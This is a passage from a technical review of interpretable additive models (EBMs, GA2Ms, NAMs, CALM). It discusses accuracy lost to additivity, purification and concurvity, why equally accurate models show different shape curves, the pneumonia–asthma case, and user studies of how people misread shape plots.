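Koike measured how much accuracy is lost to additivity by training EBMs with and without pairs on the same data. For bicycle rentals, the root-mean-square error was 99.8 bicycles an hour without pairs and 49.4 with them, compared with 56.1 for a neural network and 40.6 for XGBoost. Pairs made little difference on two classification tasks, which were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They raised AUC from 0.928 to 0.929 for predicting high incomes and from 0.829 to 0.831 for predicting diabetes. To find out how much accuracy is lost on a new dataset, an analyst has to train both kinds of model and compare them.

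### Pixels and words

TabArena contains no images or free text. Erickson and colleagues also left out datasets derived from them because it is unclear whether methods for tables are a reasonable choice for such data. There are good reasons to think that additive models are not a reasonable choice for it.

An additive model of a photograph would give each pixel a contribution that depends only on its own brightness. Objects in photographs have edges, where one pixel is bright and the next is dark, in either order, so the presence of an edge is an exclusive-or of the two pixels. If bright and dark are equally common, curves for the two pixels capture nothing about whether there is an edge between them. Position is also a problem, because a cat that moves ten pixels to the left is still a cat but now occupies pixels with different curves.

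A model that adds up a contribution from each word has the same difficulty. "Good" makes a review positive and "bad" makes it negative, but "not" reverses both, so no fixed contribution for "not" is right. The model also can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It can still sort documents by topic well, since "church" suggests religion in almost any sentence.

An additive model can be much less accurate than a neural network. The patch-by-patch bird classifier that Enouen and Liu trained identified about half as many species correctly as the full network. An additive model of pixels would also be unreadable. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with its own curve, and a curve for the redness of one pixel wouldn't answer any question people have. A neural network could first convert the photograph into meaningful features, such as "yellow wing",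 for an additive model to combine. The plots would then be readable, but they wouldn't show how the network recognised a yellow wing.

### From many good models to a simple one

Rudin argues that on many problems, people can use an interpretable model without losing accuracy. For a finite, noisy dataset, there is usually a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy, which researchers call the Rashomon set. Because the set is large, Rudin expects that it will often contain at least one model simple enough for people to understand.

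The diabetes data fit this argument well. In Koike's comparison, even logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825, and no model exceeded 0.832. Much of the outcome apparently depends on things the table doesn't record, so more flexible models can't improve predictions much. Zschech and colleagues found that linear or logistic regression came second on three of their twelve datasets, and took this as support for Rudin's view that simple models can do about as well as complex ones on structured problems.

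But a large set of good models may not contain a simple one. Infinitely many neural networks with different weights compute exclusive-or perfectly. None of them is additive, because they all give the same outputs for the four cases, and no additive model can produce those outputs. Counting models can therefore make the set look more varied than it is. The argument works best when the good models make different predictions, which is more likely when the outcomes are noisy or there is little data.

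A simple decision tree can represent exclusive-or by checking one bit and then the other. So even where Rudin is right that some simple model is accurate, that model may not be additive. For photographs, no short list of rules or curves over raw pixels is known to come close to a neural network's accuracy. Rudin's proposal for images is a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. It is easier to follow than an ordinary network but much less transparent than an additive model's curves.

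Someone also has to decide what counts as nearly the same accuracy. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, reducing its shortfall from a perfect score by 20.6%, the average on TabArena, would give an AUC of about 0.921. A hospital might accept the lower AUC for a model its doctors can check, while a company that filters fraud might not. Rudin's practical demand, as Zschech and colleagues describe it, is that developers of critical applications should first show that no interpretable model can match the black box. That demand still holds despite the objection, because it doesn't assume that a good simple model always exists.

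### Ways to recover accuracy

Better training doesn't remove the restriction. GAMformer, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as the first foundation model for additive models, produces all the curves for a new table in a single pass. The result is still a sum of curves, so it will fail on exclusive-or like any other additive model, and recovering the lost accuracy takes a different kind of model.

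Pair functions are the usual choice, and there are now several ways to find the right pairs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) takes them from foundation models. Pairs halved the error for bicycle rentals, but they make a model harder to read in two ways. Each pair adds a heat map, and the EBMs in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* had about 15 pairs on average. The effect of one feature is also spread across several plots. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day appeared in one curve and seven heat maps. Moving the hour from 8 to 10 on a working day lowered the predicted rentals by 257 to 430 in most cases, and no single plot showed the size of the drop in a given case.

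The heat maps can also be simpler. Koike restricts each one to a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 of these, the error on the bicycle data was 66.0, much lower than with separate curves (99.8) but higher than with free-form pairs (49.4).

Some interactions involve three or more features. In one artificial dataset from the *Interpretability-by-Design* experiments, the curve for x3 depends on the signs of both x1 and x2. An additive model captured 48% of the variance and a GA2M captured 71%. Functions of three features, like those in Enouen and Liu's bicycle model, could represent this interaction. But a table of 20 features has 1,140 possible triples, and a heat map can't show a function of three features. A single function of all 20 features can represent any relationship, but it is a black box.

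Another option is to drop the additive form. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, build decision trees that use a curve at each branch. An ordinary tree sends a case left if, for example, age is below 67. Theirs sends it left if the curve's value at that age is zero or less, so one branch can separate the middle-aged from both the young and the old. On a toy problem, two such branches replaced six ordinary ones. Trees handle interactions naturally because later branches can depend on earlier ones, but they become harder to follow as they get deeper.

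### Models that are additive within regions

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes CALM, a model that still adds up the features' contributions but gives a feature several curves. A few yes-or-no questions about the other features determine which curve applies. In the bicycle model, the hour has separate curves for working days and days off. At 8 in the morning, it contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off.

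Training starts with a black box, by default XGBoost. For each feature, the algorithm measures how much the feature's effect on the black box's output varies from case to case. It then searches for conditions on the other features that split the cases into regions where the effect varies less, and keeps the splits that most help a sum of curves reproduce the black box. Finally, it fits the curves to the real outcomes, so the black box determines only the regions.

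When limited to two questions per feature, CALM added an average of about eight curves to an additive model. It was never clearly less accurate than the additive model, and where XGBoost was more accurate than the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. EBMs with pairs did better than CALM on 8 of the 14 regression tasks and 3 of the 10 classification tasks, and worse on only one of the 24. But on the artificial data with the three-feature interaction, CALM captured 99% of the variance.

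Accuracy improves with more questions. In regression, one question per feature closed 17% of the gap and three closed 49%, but each extra question doubled the number of interactions to read about. With 12 features and up to four curves each, the curves could combine into almost 17 million different additive models.

The plots also have to be read more carefully than those of an ordinary additive model. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 and another from 7 onwards. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also changes the contribution of temperature, which the curve for the hour doesn't include. CALM marks such places with a dotted line and an arrow. Between 6 and 7, the change missing from the hour's curve adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the case.

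One stated advantage of CALM over a GA2M is that each feature has one contribution to each prediction. This is true of a given CALM, but the contribution can depend on an arbitrary choice. For exclusive-or, a CALM could use a rising curve for x1 when x2 is 0 and a falling one when x2 is 1. At (1, 1), x1 would then contribute −1/2 and x2 nothing. A CALM that used the two curves for x2 instead would make exactly the same predictions, but at (1, 1) x2 would contribute −1/2 and x1 nothing.

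## Why equally accurate additive models can disagree

Two additive models trained on the same patients can predict equally well and still have different curves for blood pressure. The models may be the same function, split differently between curves for single features and heat maps for pairs of features. Two features may carry the same information, so a model can attribute the effect to either one. Or there may be too few patients at some blood pressures to determine the shape of the curve there.

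### One function written in two ways

A GA2M can divide a function between its curves and its heat maps in many ways. For the product of two bits, one version has flat curves and puts the whole function, x1x2, in the heat map. Another version has sloping curves:

x1x2 = −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2 + (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2)

The last term is the new heat map, which is 1/4 when the bits match and −1/4 when they differ. Both versions give the same output in all four cases. But neither bit appears to have an effect of its own in the first version's plots, while each bit appears to raise the output by 1/2 in the second's. Bordt and von Luxburg note that this ambiguity begins as soon as a model may contain interactions.

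*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing the version in which the curves account for as much of the function as they can and the heat map contains only the rest. The paper's algorithm, purification, subtracts each row's average from every cell in that row of the heat map and adds it to the matching point on the curve. It does the same with the columns and repeats until every row and column averages zero. Each step adds to one plot exactly what it subtracts from another, so the predictions never change.

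For the product of two fair bits, the row for x1 = 0 contains two zeros. The row for x1 = 1 contains 0 and 1, so the algorithm moves their average of 1/2 to the curve for x1, leaving −1/2 and 1/2. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, and moving those averages to the curve for x2 leaves 1/4 or −1/4 in every cell. Centring the curves then gives the functional ANOVA of the model.

Purification can change a plot greatly. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the original heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which Lengerich and colleagues traced to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The problem is smaller in EBMs because they fit the curves first and the pairs afterwards. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but substantially changed the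 curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test that appeared in many pairs.

The averages also depend on how common each combination of values is. If a model computes the exclusive-or of two independent bits, x1 and x2, its purified curve for x1 rises by 1 − 2p, where p is the share of cases in which x2 is 1. The same model's curve therefore rises by 0.8 if p is 0.1, is flat if p is 0.5, and falls by 0.8 if p is 0.9. Lengerich and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they purified a model trained to imitate COMPAS scores. The strength of the effects varied considerably depending on whether they weighted all combinations equally, by their frequency in the data, or by a mixture of the two. They regard the true distribution as the correct choice, but an analyst can only estimate it. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore purify the same model correctly and publish different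 age curves.

### Features that duplicate each other

Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1. The models 2x1, x1 + x2 and 2x2 then make the same prediction for every case in the data, but the first attributes it entirely to x1, the second divides it equally between x1 and x2, and the third attributes it entirely to x2. The model 100x1 − 98x2 also makes the same predictions, but its terms are two steep lines that almost cancel.

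This is concurvity, and purification can't remove it because these models have no interactions. The models are different functions. If someone mistypes an entry so that x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the first three output 2, 1 and 0. The original data contain no such case, so accuracy on them can't distinguish the models.

More generally, concurvity exists when some set of curves, not all of them zero, adds up to a constant on every row of the data. Adding any multiple of those curves to a model changes its predictions only by a constant, which the intercept can absorb. Checking the features for correlation may not reveal concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x1 is normally distributed around zero and x2 is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve for x1 reproduces x2 exactly.

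*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) traces worries about concurvity to the 1989 paper by Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani. Neural networks have made concurvity a worse problem. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network flexible enough to fit any values on the training rows can always reproduce the other features' contributions on those rows. In a NAM, a blood test recorded to many decimal places might give almost every patient a unique value, and a wiggly enough curve for that test could then absorb the effect of age.

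Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs on Californian house prices, changing only the random starting weights. The curve for median income was much the same each time, but the importance of correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, varied much more. The contributions of the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other out.

To remedy this, they add a penalty during training, equal to a chosen multiple of the average of |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))| over all pairs of features. On the housing data, the penalty reduced this average from about 0.2 to 0.05, and the contributions of households and population became small. The prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

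The penalty makes each model easier to read, but it can't determine which of several correlated features is the relevant one. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM one relevant feature and an exact copy of it, the penalised model used one of them, and was as likely to use the copy as the original. When the second feature was only 90% correlated with the first, the model used the relevant one more often. On the housing data, the importance of latitude fell into two clusters across the 60 penalised runs, presumably because some runs relied on latitude and others on longitude. A reader who sees only one of those models can't tell from its plot that another run might have relied on the other feature.

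Concurvity is a reason to distrust some curves, but not all of them. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares four ways of fitting an additive model to the same data and finds that the curves match closely, even though one method produces staircases and others produce smooth lines. It concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one of them has not finished training. The exception is strongly correlated features, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms in its data.

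### Similar accuracy, different curves

Curves can disagree where data are scarce, even if no features overlap. Suppose only three patients in a table are over 95, and one of them died. A model that gives each of them a 15% risk assigns these outcomes a probability of 0.15 × 0.85², or 10.8%. A model that gives each of them a 60% risk assigns the outcomes 0.6 × 0.4², or 9.6%. If the risk at 94 is 35%, one age curve drops at 95 and the other jumps, yet they fit the data almost equally well. The shape then depends mostly on the training method.

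*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods of fitting additive models on ten datasets, which ranged from 457 patients with suspected heart disease to 284,807 card payments. Two of the methods were an ordinary EBM, which takes the features in turn, and a "best-first" EBM, in which each new tree uses whichever feature reduces the error most. The best-first version is sparser, meaning it relies on fewer features. Two more were splines and the fused lasso, which penalises every change between neighbouring values and so produces flat stretches with a few jumps. The other five were logistic regression, two variants of it, and two versions of XGBoost with a single split per tree.

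The leading methods were almost equally accurate. Averaged over the ten datasets, the AUC was 0.866 for the EBM and XGBoost, 0.865 for splines, 0.864 for the fused lasso and 0.862 for the best-first EBM. XGBoost with deeper trees, which can represent interactions, also reached 0.866.

The models' curves differed far more than their accuracy. On a dataset of 6,172 Florida defendants that is the source of much of the argument about COMPAS, the best-first EBM had an AUC of 0.745 and a nearly flat curve for race. The spline model had an AUC of 0.743 and a curve that showed a strong effect of race. For length of stay, the fused lasso's curve was flat, while the spline's rose steeply. The differences in AUC were much smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same method, so they are no reason to prefer one set of curves.

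The best-first model's flat curve for race means only that the model makes almost no direct use of race. Other features correlated with race could carry the same information. An auditor who saw only this model might mistake the flat curve for proof that the data contain no racial pattern.

### Losses for small groups

Sparse models can also predict worse for small groups. A feature that matters to only a few people reduces the overall error very little, so a method that always picks the most useful feature may never get to it. Chang and colleagues compared the loss, a measure of prediction error, of the best-first EBM with that of the ordinary EBM:

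| Data | Group | People | Change in loss with best-first EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | All | 6,172 | +0.5% |
| | Black | 3,175 | +0.7% |
| | White | 2,103 | 0.0% |
| | Other | 343 | +1.5% |
| | Asian | 31 | +6.5% |
| | Native American | 11 | −2.3% |
| High income | All | 32,561 | +5.3% |
| | White | 27,816 | +5.2% |
| | Black | 3,124 | +5.4% |
| | Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | +5.6% |
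| | American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | +7.1% |
| | Other | 271 | +19.1% |

The income data fit the explanation well, since the extra loss grows steadily as the groups get smaller. The reoffending data are much weaker evidence, because the largest increase comes from a group of 31 people, and the smallest group, with 11, did better under the sparse model.

Chang and colleagues also removed race from the ordinary EBM. Overall loss rose by less than 0.2% on both datasets, but it rose by 6.1% for the 31 Asian defendants and by 5.6% for the 311 people in the American Indian or Eskimo group. So a developer who deletes a sensitive feature and checks only overall accuracy could miss harm to a small group.

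### Jumps in intensive care

Methods that allow jumps in their curves can reveal problems in the data that smooth curves hide. Chang and colleagues trained models to predict deaths among 24,508 intensive-care patients. One feature was the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs get oxygen into the blood. The EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in risk at a ratio of 332. The drop appeared because staff usually hadn't measured the ratio in healthier patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average, 332.

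The fused lasso also showed the drop. The spline couldn't bend sharply enough, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimated the risk of patients in that range. A doctor looking at the spline would have seen a plausible smooth curve and no sign of the problem.

The EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225 that the splines and the fused lasso did not show. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively once their pressure passes these thresholds, so patients just above them do better. This is plausible, but such steps can also appear without any effect of treatment. When the researchers kept the real patients' features and generated new outcomes from a spline model with a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

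In the full version of that experiment, Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from five known models and measured how well each method recovered the true curves. Methods tended to do best on outcomes from their own kind of model. The researchers scored the methods on a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, then took each method's lowest score across the five models and averaged it over six datasets. The fused lasso scored 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35.

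They nevertheless rank the EBM first overall, half a point ahead of XGBoost, by adding up each model's ranks on six criteria. One criterion is using many features, on which the EBM comes first and XGBoost fourth. Rich Caruana, a co-author, also helped develop EBMs. Their results support fitting several kinds of additive model and comparing the curves more than relying on EBMs alone.

### Mapping the good models

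Trying a handful of training methods yields only a few examples of good models. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to describe the whole set. They fix the places where each curve may step, so that a model is a list of numbers, one for each step's height and one for the intercept. They then set a limit on the loss, typically 1% above the best model's, and search for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region of models within that limit. Almost every point in the ellipsoid is a good model, and sampling from it is fast. If two features nearly duplicate each other, the ellipsoid should be long in the direction that moves credit from one to the other.

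With this map, an analyst can make claims about all the good models in it. Zhong and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance that each feature could have on a diabetes dataset. Glucose was the most important feature in every good model, and it remained important even in the one that relied on it least. This is much better evidence of glucose's importance than a tall curve in a single model's plot.

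The map can also show that a feature of a plot is unreliable. Zhong and colleagues' starting model for the intensive-care data had a deep dip in the PF ratio curve near 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 also had a drop there, but in some of the others the curve jumped up instead. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because the step contains only about one patient in 8,000, so its height hardly affects the loss. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' explanation of the drop at 332, where the filled-in values should put many patients. Both explanations could be right if the sparse step lies just beside the filled-in value.

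Finding an ellipsoid took between 5 and 18 minutes, and each ellipsoid covers only one choice of steps. Zhong and colleagues can derive the ellipsoids for simpler curves, in which neighbouring steps merge, in under a millisecond each. But steps can merge in a great many ways, and the researchers leave open how a person could understand them all.

### Confidence bands

A less demanding option is to draw a band around each curve. Fang and colleagues propose a running-average version of the EBM that provides such bands. They tested the corresponding intervals for whole predictions on simulated data with 1,000 rows and five features. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Those from retraining an ordinary EBM on resampled data did so 29% of the time, and those from the new method did so 95% of the time. The new intervals were almost seven times as wide, and the new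 method's predictions were less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.66 instead of 0.51.

Like an EBM's ordinary error bars, the bands show only how much a curve might change with new data. They don't cover the difference between an EBM's curve and a spline's. The theory assumes that the true relationship is additive and that its curves have no jumps, so it excludes sudden effects at treatment thresholds. It doesn't yet cover yes-or-no outcomes such as death.

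The bands also cannot show which feature should get credit for an effect when features duplicate each other. The proofs assume that features are distinct enough for the model to separate their effects, and the fastest version of the method assumes almost no concurvity. The bands are therefore most trustworthy for features that overlap little with others, and models were already less likely to disagree about those features.

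### Stability in insurance pricing

Insurers retrain their models regularly as new claims come in, and they may have to explain why the age curve has changed since last year. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) proposes a measure of such changes. The measure sums the squared differences between the new and old contributions of every curve and heat map for each customer, then averages these sums over all customers.

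This measure can detect changes that don't show up in the predictions. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and retraining turns the model 2x1 into x1 + x2. No prediction changes, but the contribution of x1 changes by −x1 and that of x2 by x2, so the measure is 1 + 1 = 2. Côté and Côté also found that large changes in the curves of real models did not always mean large changes in a customer's prediction, because changes in different curves can offset each other.

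They simulated an update on three public car insurance datasets, each with between 100,021 and 183,999 policyholders. On the dataset they analysed in most detail, linear models were the most stable, followed by EBMs and then additive models with splines. EBMs predicted better than both. Much of the splines' instability came from the curve for the age of the car, particularly for old cars, because there were few of them. In the EBM for the number of claims, many of the least stable parts were pair functions that the algorithm had selected in only one of the two trainings.

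One way to stabilise an EBM is to start retraining from the old model's predictions. This roughly halved the instability in eight of nine comparisons and usually changed the prediction error by less than 1%. The method is useful for an insurer that doesn't want to confuse its customers or regulator, but stability is not evidence that the curves are right. If the old model happened to assign an effect to x1 instead of its copy, the new model will tend to do so too.

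### Reading a plot as a fact about the world

The curves of the model someone actually uses can still explain its predictions, even if an equally accurate model has contradictory curves. If a lender uses 2x1, a plot that attributes the whole prediction to x1 describes that model correctly, even though 2x2 would have predicted equally well.

The objection is stronger against a GA2M. Its plots add up to the model's prediction, but how much of the total belongs to age alone depends on how the analyst splits the function between curves and heat maps. Purification determines that split only after someone has chosen the weights. A single feature's contribution in a GA2M is therefore partly a convention, even when it is used only to describe the model.

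The objection holds when people use the plot to draw conclusions about patients or defendants. A flat curve for race in one model is poor evidence that race and reoffending are unrelated in the data, because an equally accurate model has a steep one. A pattern that appears in every good additive model, like the importance of glucose, is better evidence, but only of an association, since all those models learned from the same data and could share its gaps.

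Neural networks have the same ambiguity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures how much near-optimal models differ in their predictions and in the features they rely on. It notes that computing the exact set of near-optimal networks is generally intractable, so it works with the networks that particular training procedures produce.

Equally accurate neural networks can also disagree, but the disagreement is harder to see. Two analysts with additive models can plot their PF ratio curves together and see exactly where they differ. With two neural networks, they would have to compare scores from a post-hoc method, and those scores can differ because the networks differ or because the analysts chose different value functions.

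## What people learn and misread from shape functions

A plot is useful only if readers draw the right conclusion from it. In the best-known case, plots revealed a pattern in a pneumonia model that could have led to patients' deaths. Experiments have shown, however, that people can read values off the plots correctly and still miss serious faults in the underlying data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

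In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). But another method, which produces readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

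Pneumonia patients with asthma in the data did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. If a hospital had relied on a model that learned this pattern when deciding whom to send home, it could have denied these patients that treatment.

Suppose 90% of patients with asthma go to intensive care, and 5% of them die, compared with 20% of the patients with asthma who don't go. Overall, 6.5% of patients with asthma die. If 10% of patients without asthma die, an accurate model has to give having asthma a lower contribution than not having it, by about 0.47 in log-odds. A hospital that trusted this model and sent 1,000 patients with asthma home might see 200 deaths instead of 65. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the danger, because most of those with asthma also received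 intensive care.

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky for a clinical trial and used logistic regression instead. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as removing the feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

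Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. It had 46 single-feature plots and 10 heat maps, and its plot for asthma again showed a lower risk. On 4,352 patients held back from training, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Caruana and colleagues didn't retrain the neural networks but report that the old ones had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That would put them at roughly 0.86, so the readable model seems to have given up almost no accuracy here. A later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, likewise describes the additive model as equal in accuracy to the best of those networks.

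The plots also raised questions the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered normal heart rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value.

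### What it took to notice

An explanation of a single prediction could also have shown the asthma pattern. Even in a neural network that had learned the pattern, most patients with asthma would probably have a negative Shapley value for asthma.

However, a doctor would have had to look at the right patients. If 2% of patients have some condition, a doctor who checks the explanations for ten random patients has an 82% chance of seeing nobody who has it. The display might also omit the important score. For a second model, which predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that raised each patient's risk most. A list like that would leave out asthma in the pneumonia model, because asthma lowered the predicted risk. Plotting the asthma scores of all patients would solve both problems, but that is a model-level explanation.

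The asthma plot correctly described the model, and the model correctly described the data, but the plot didn't show that the pattern was dangerous. To see the danger, a reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that doctors therefore treat these patients differently, and that the hospital planned to use the predictions to decide who would get that treatment. If the feature had been a new blood test whose effect nobody knew, a reader might have taken the same pattern for a discovery.

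### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs for the asthma term. A developer can delete it, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the earlier worked example, the elderly patient with asthma had a 21% predicted chance of dying. Deleting the asthma term, which contributed −0.4, raises that chance to 29%. Changing the term's contribution to +0.4 raises the chance to 38%.

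The data can't show which of these is right, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care, so an expert has to supply the number. The edited model will probably fit the recorded deaths slightly worse than the original, so its developers have to accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for a safer model.

Editing one plot may not remove the whole effect. If some patients with asthma also have chronic lung disease on their records, the curve for that disease will still lower their predicted risk. If the developer deletes the asthma term and retrains the model, other curves may absorb part of its effect. Any heat map that includes asthma also needs checking.

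Experts may also disagree about what to edit. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked twelve hospital doctors to review eight plots from a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care. The researchers chose four plots that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors decided whether the model should keep each plot. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Hegselmann and colleagues think this is because some doctors kept most plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched what they knew. The error in the asthma story was unusually clear. When a plot is less obviously wrong, the edited model may depend heavily on which doctor edits it.

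### Reading a plot correctly

The same doctors were fairly good at reading the plots. After a ten-minute video, they were right 91% of the time when asked to read a risk from a plot or to find a value with a given risk. They were right 83% of the time when asked to judge statements such as "a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than one of 30". Guessing would give 50%, so they would score about 83% if they knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Their median rating of their own understanding was "Certain".

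That confidence seems a little high for people who got one statement in six wrong. The sample was also small, with only twelve doctors from one department. The study had no comparison group that used another kind of explanation, so it can't show whether additive models are easier to read than the alternatives.

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained additive models to copy the predictions of black boxes. Other copies, including trees that represented interactions, tended to match the black boxes more closely. But the machine learning practitioners in their user study did various tasks better with the additive explanations. They found large trees overwhelming and linear explanations too simple to trust. The explanations that people used best were therefore not the most faithful, a conflict that doesn't arise when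 the additive model makes the predictions itself.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports the other comparison, a survey of 197 data scientists. Some saw plots of an additive model built with InterpretML, and the rest saw SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with almost the same accuracy. Those who saw the additive model answered more factual questions about the plots correctly, such as which feature ranked third in importance. They also reported less mental effort and more confidence in their understanding. This is good evidence about those displays, but the two groups saw different models as well as different explanations, and some of the researchers had helped create InterpretML.

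### Missing the fault

The rest of the study was much less favourable to both tools. Before the survey, Kaur and colleagues watched eleven data scientists use one tool or the other on census data about who earned more than $50,000. They had planted several faults in the data, and counted a participant as finding a fault if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
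|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features containing the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The first fault produced a large spike in the age plot at 38. One participant using the additive model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because the tools were popular or the plots looked transparent.

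In the survey, only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the vertical axis of a curve or SHAP plot, and another 7.5% were partly right. Many just repeated the axis label, and almost half showed no understanding of it. People often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. This would be a serious error with an additive model of yes-or-no outcomes, because its curves show contributions in log-odds.

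Kaur and colleagues also gave about half of the participants nonsensical explanations, swapping the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and those with the additive model were more sceptical than those with SHAP. But they did not rate the model's readiness for use significantly differently from participants who saw the real explanations. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model. Those with more machine learning experience tended to be more cautious.

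The pneumonia researchers and these data scientists had similar kinds of plot. But the pneumonia researchers were deciding whether a model was safe enough for patients and could consult medical experts, while most of the data scientists had never seen the census data. That may explain much of the difference.

### Perceived ease

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked people to rate how much mental effort plots took to read, which is simpler than testing whether they understood them. They chose 144 plots from 1,120 curves that three kinds of additive model had learned from 20 datasets. They removed the feature names and standardised the axes. They recruited 83 people and excluded the 26 who made any mistake on a five-question test of reading line graphs. The remaining 57 rated the plots from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very,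 very high effort).

The best predictor of a plot's average rating was its number of kinks, meaning places where the curve stops rising and starts falling or the reverse. The fitted formula is

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula predicts an effort of 3.9 for a plot with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. The first kink adds almost a full point, but the twelfth adds only 0.11. The formula explains 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 73.2% for a version without the logarithm.

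In a preliminary analysis, Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values on plots with higher predicted effort, so effort may be related to correctness. But someone can read the values correctly and still miss a fault in the model. The asthma plot, for example, has only two values, so it must be one of the easiest plots in the pneumonia model to read.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. For *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues trained 92 EBMs to predict bicycle rentals. The models were similarly accurate but differed in level of detail and in how many features and heat maps they had. The 108 participants, all with management experience, played managers of a bicycle company. They first rated several models for helpfulness. Then 53 participants received a model that an algorithm had chosen to suit their ratings,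 and the other 55 received a random one. Everyone then wrote down five insights for the business.

The algorithm chose 44 different models for the 53 people, but drawing 53 times at random from the 92 models would produce about 40 different ones. This variety is therefore weak evidence for Rosenberger and colleagues' conclusion that people need different models. Better evidence is that individual users tended to be consistent in whether they liked models with a particular setting. Even so, people who got a model that suited their ratings scored no higher for their insights, averaging 1.82 out of 6 compared with 1.88 in the other group, and the two groups found their models equally easy to use. Both groups also rated their models as very useful, although most of their insights only described the plots.

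### Too jagged or too many

Koike argues that being able to plot a model doesn't make it auditable. An EBM's heat maps often have irregular contours and sharp local changes, and a practitioner who can't describe such a shape can't compare it with what experts know. His evidence is pictures of fitted models, so it doesn't show how readers would cope, but the doctors in the Hegselmann study made similar complaints. Seven comments were about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a feature, seven were about heat maps with weak patterns and no clear borders, and five were about steps too narrow to see or to find with the cursor. The doctors still judged statements about heat maps roughly as accurately as statements about curves. So people can answer specific questions about an irregular plot, but deciding whether its whole shape is medically sensible seems much harder.

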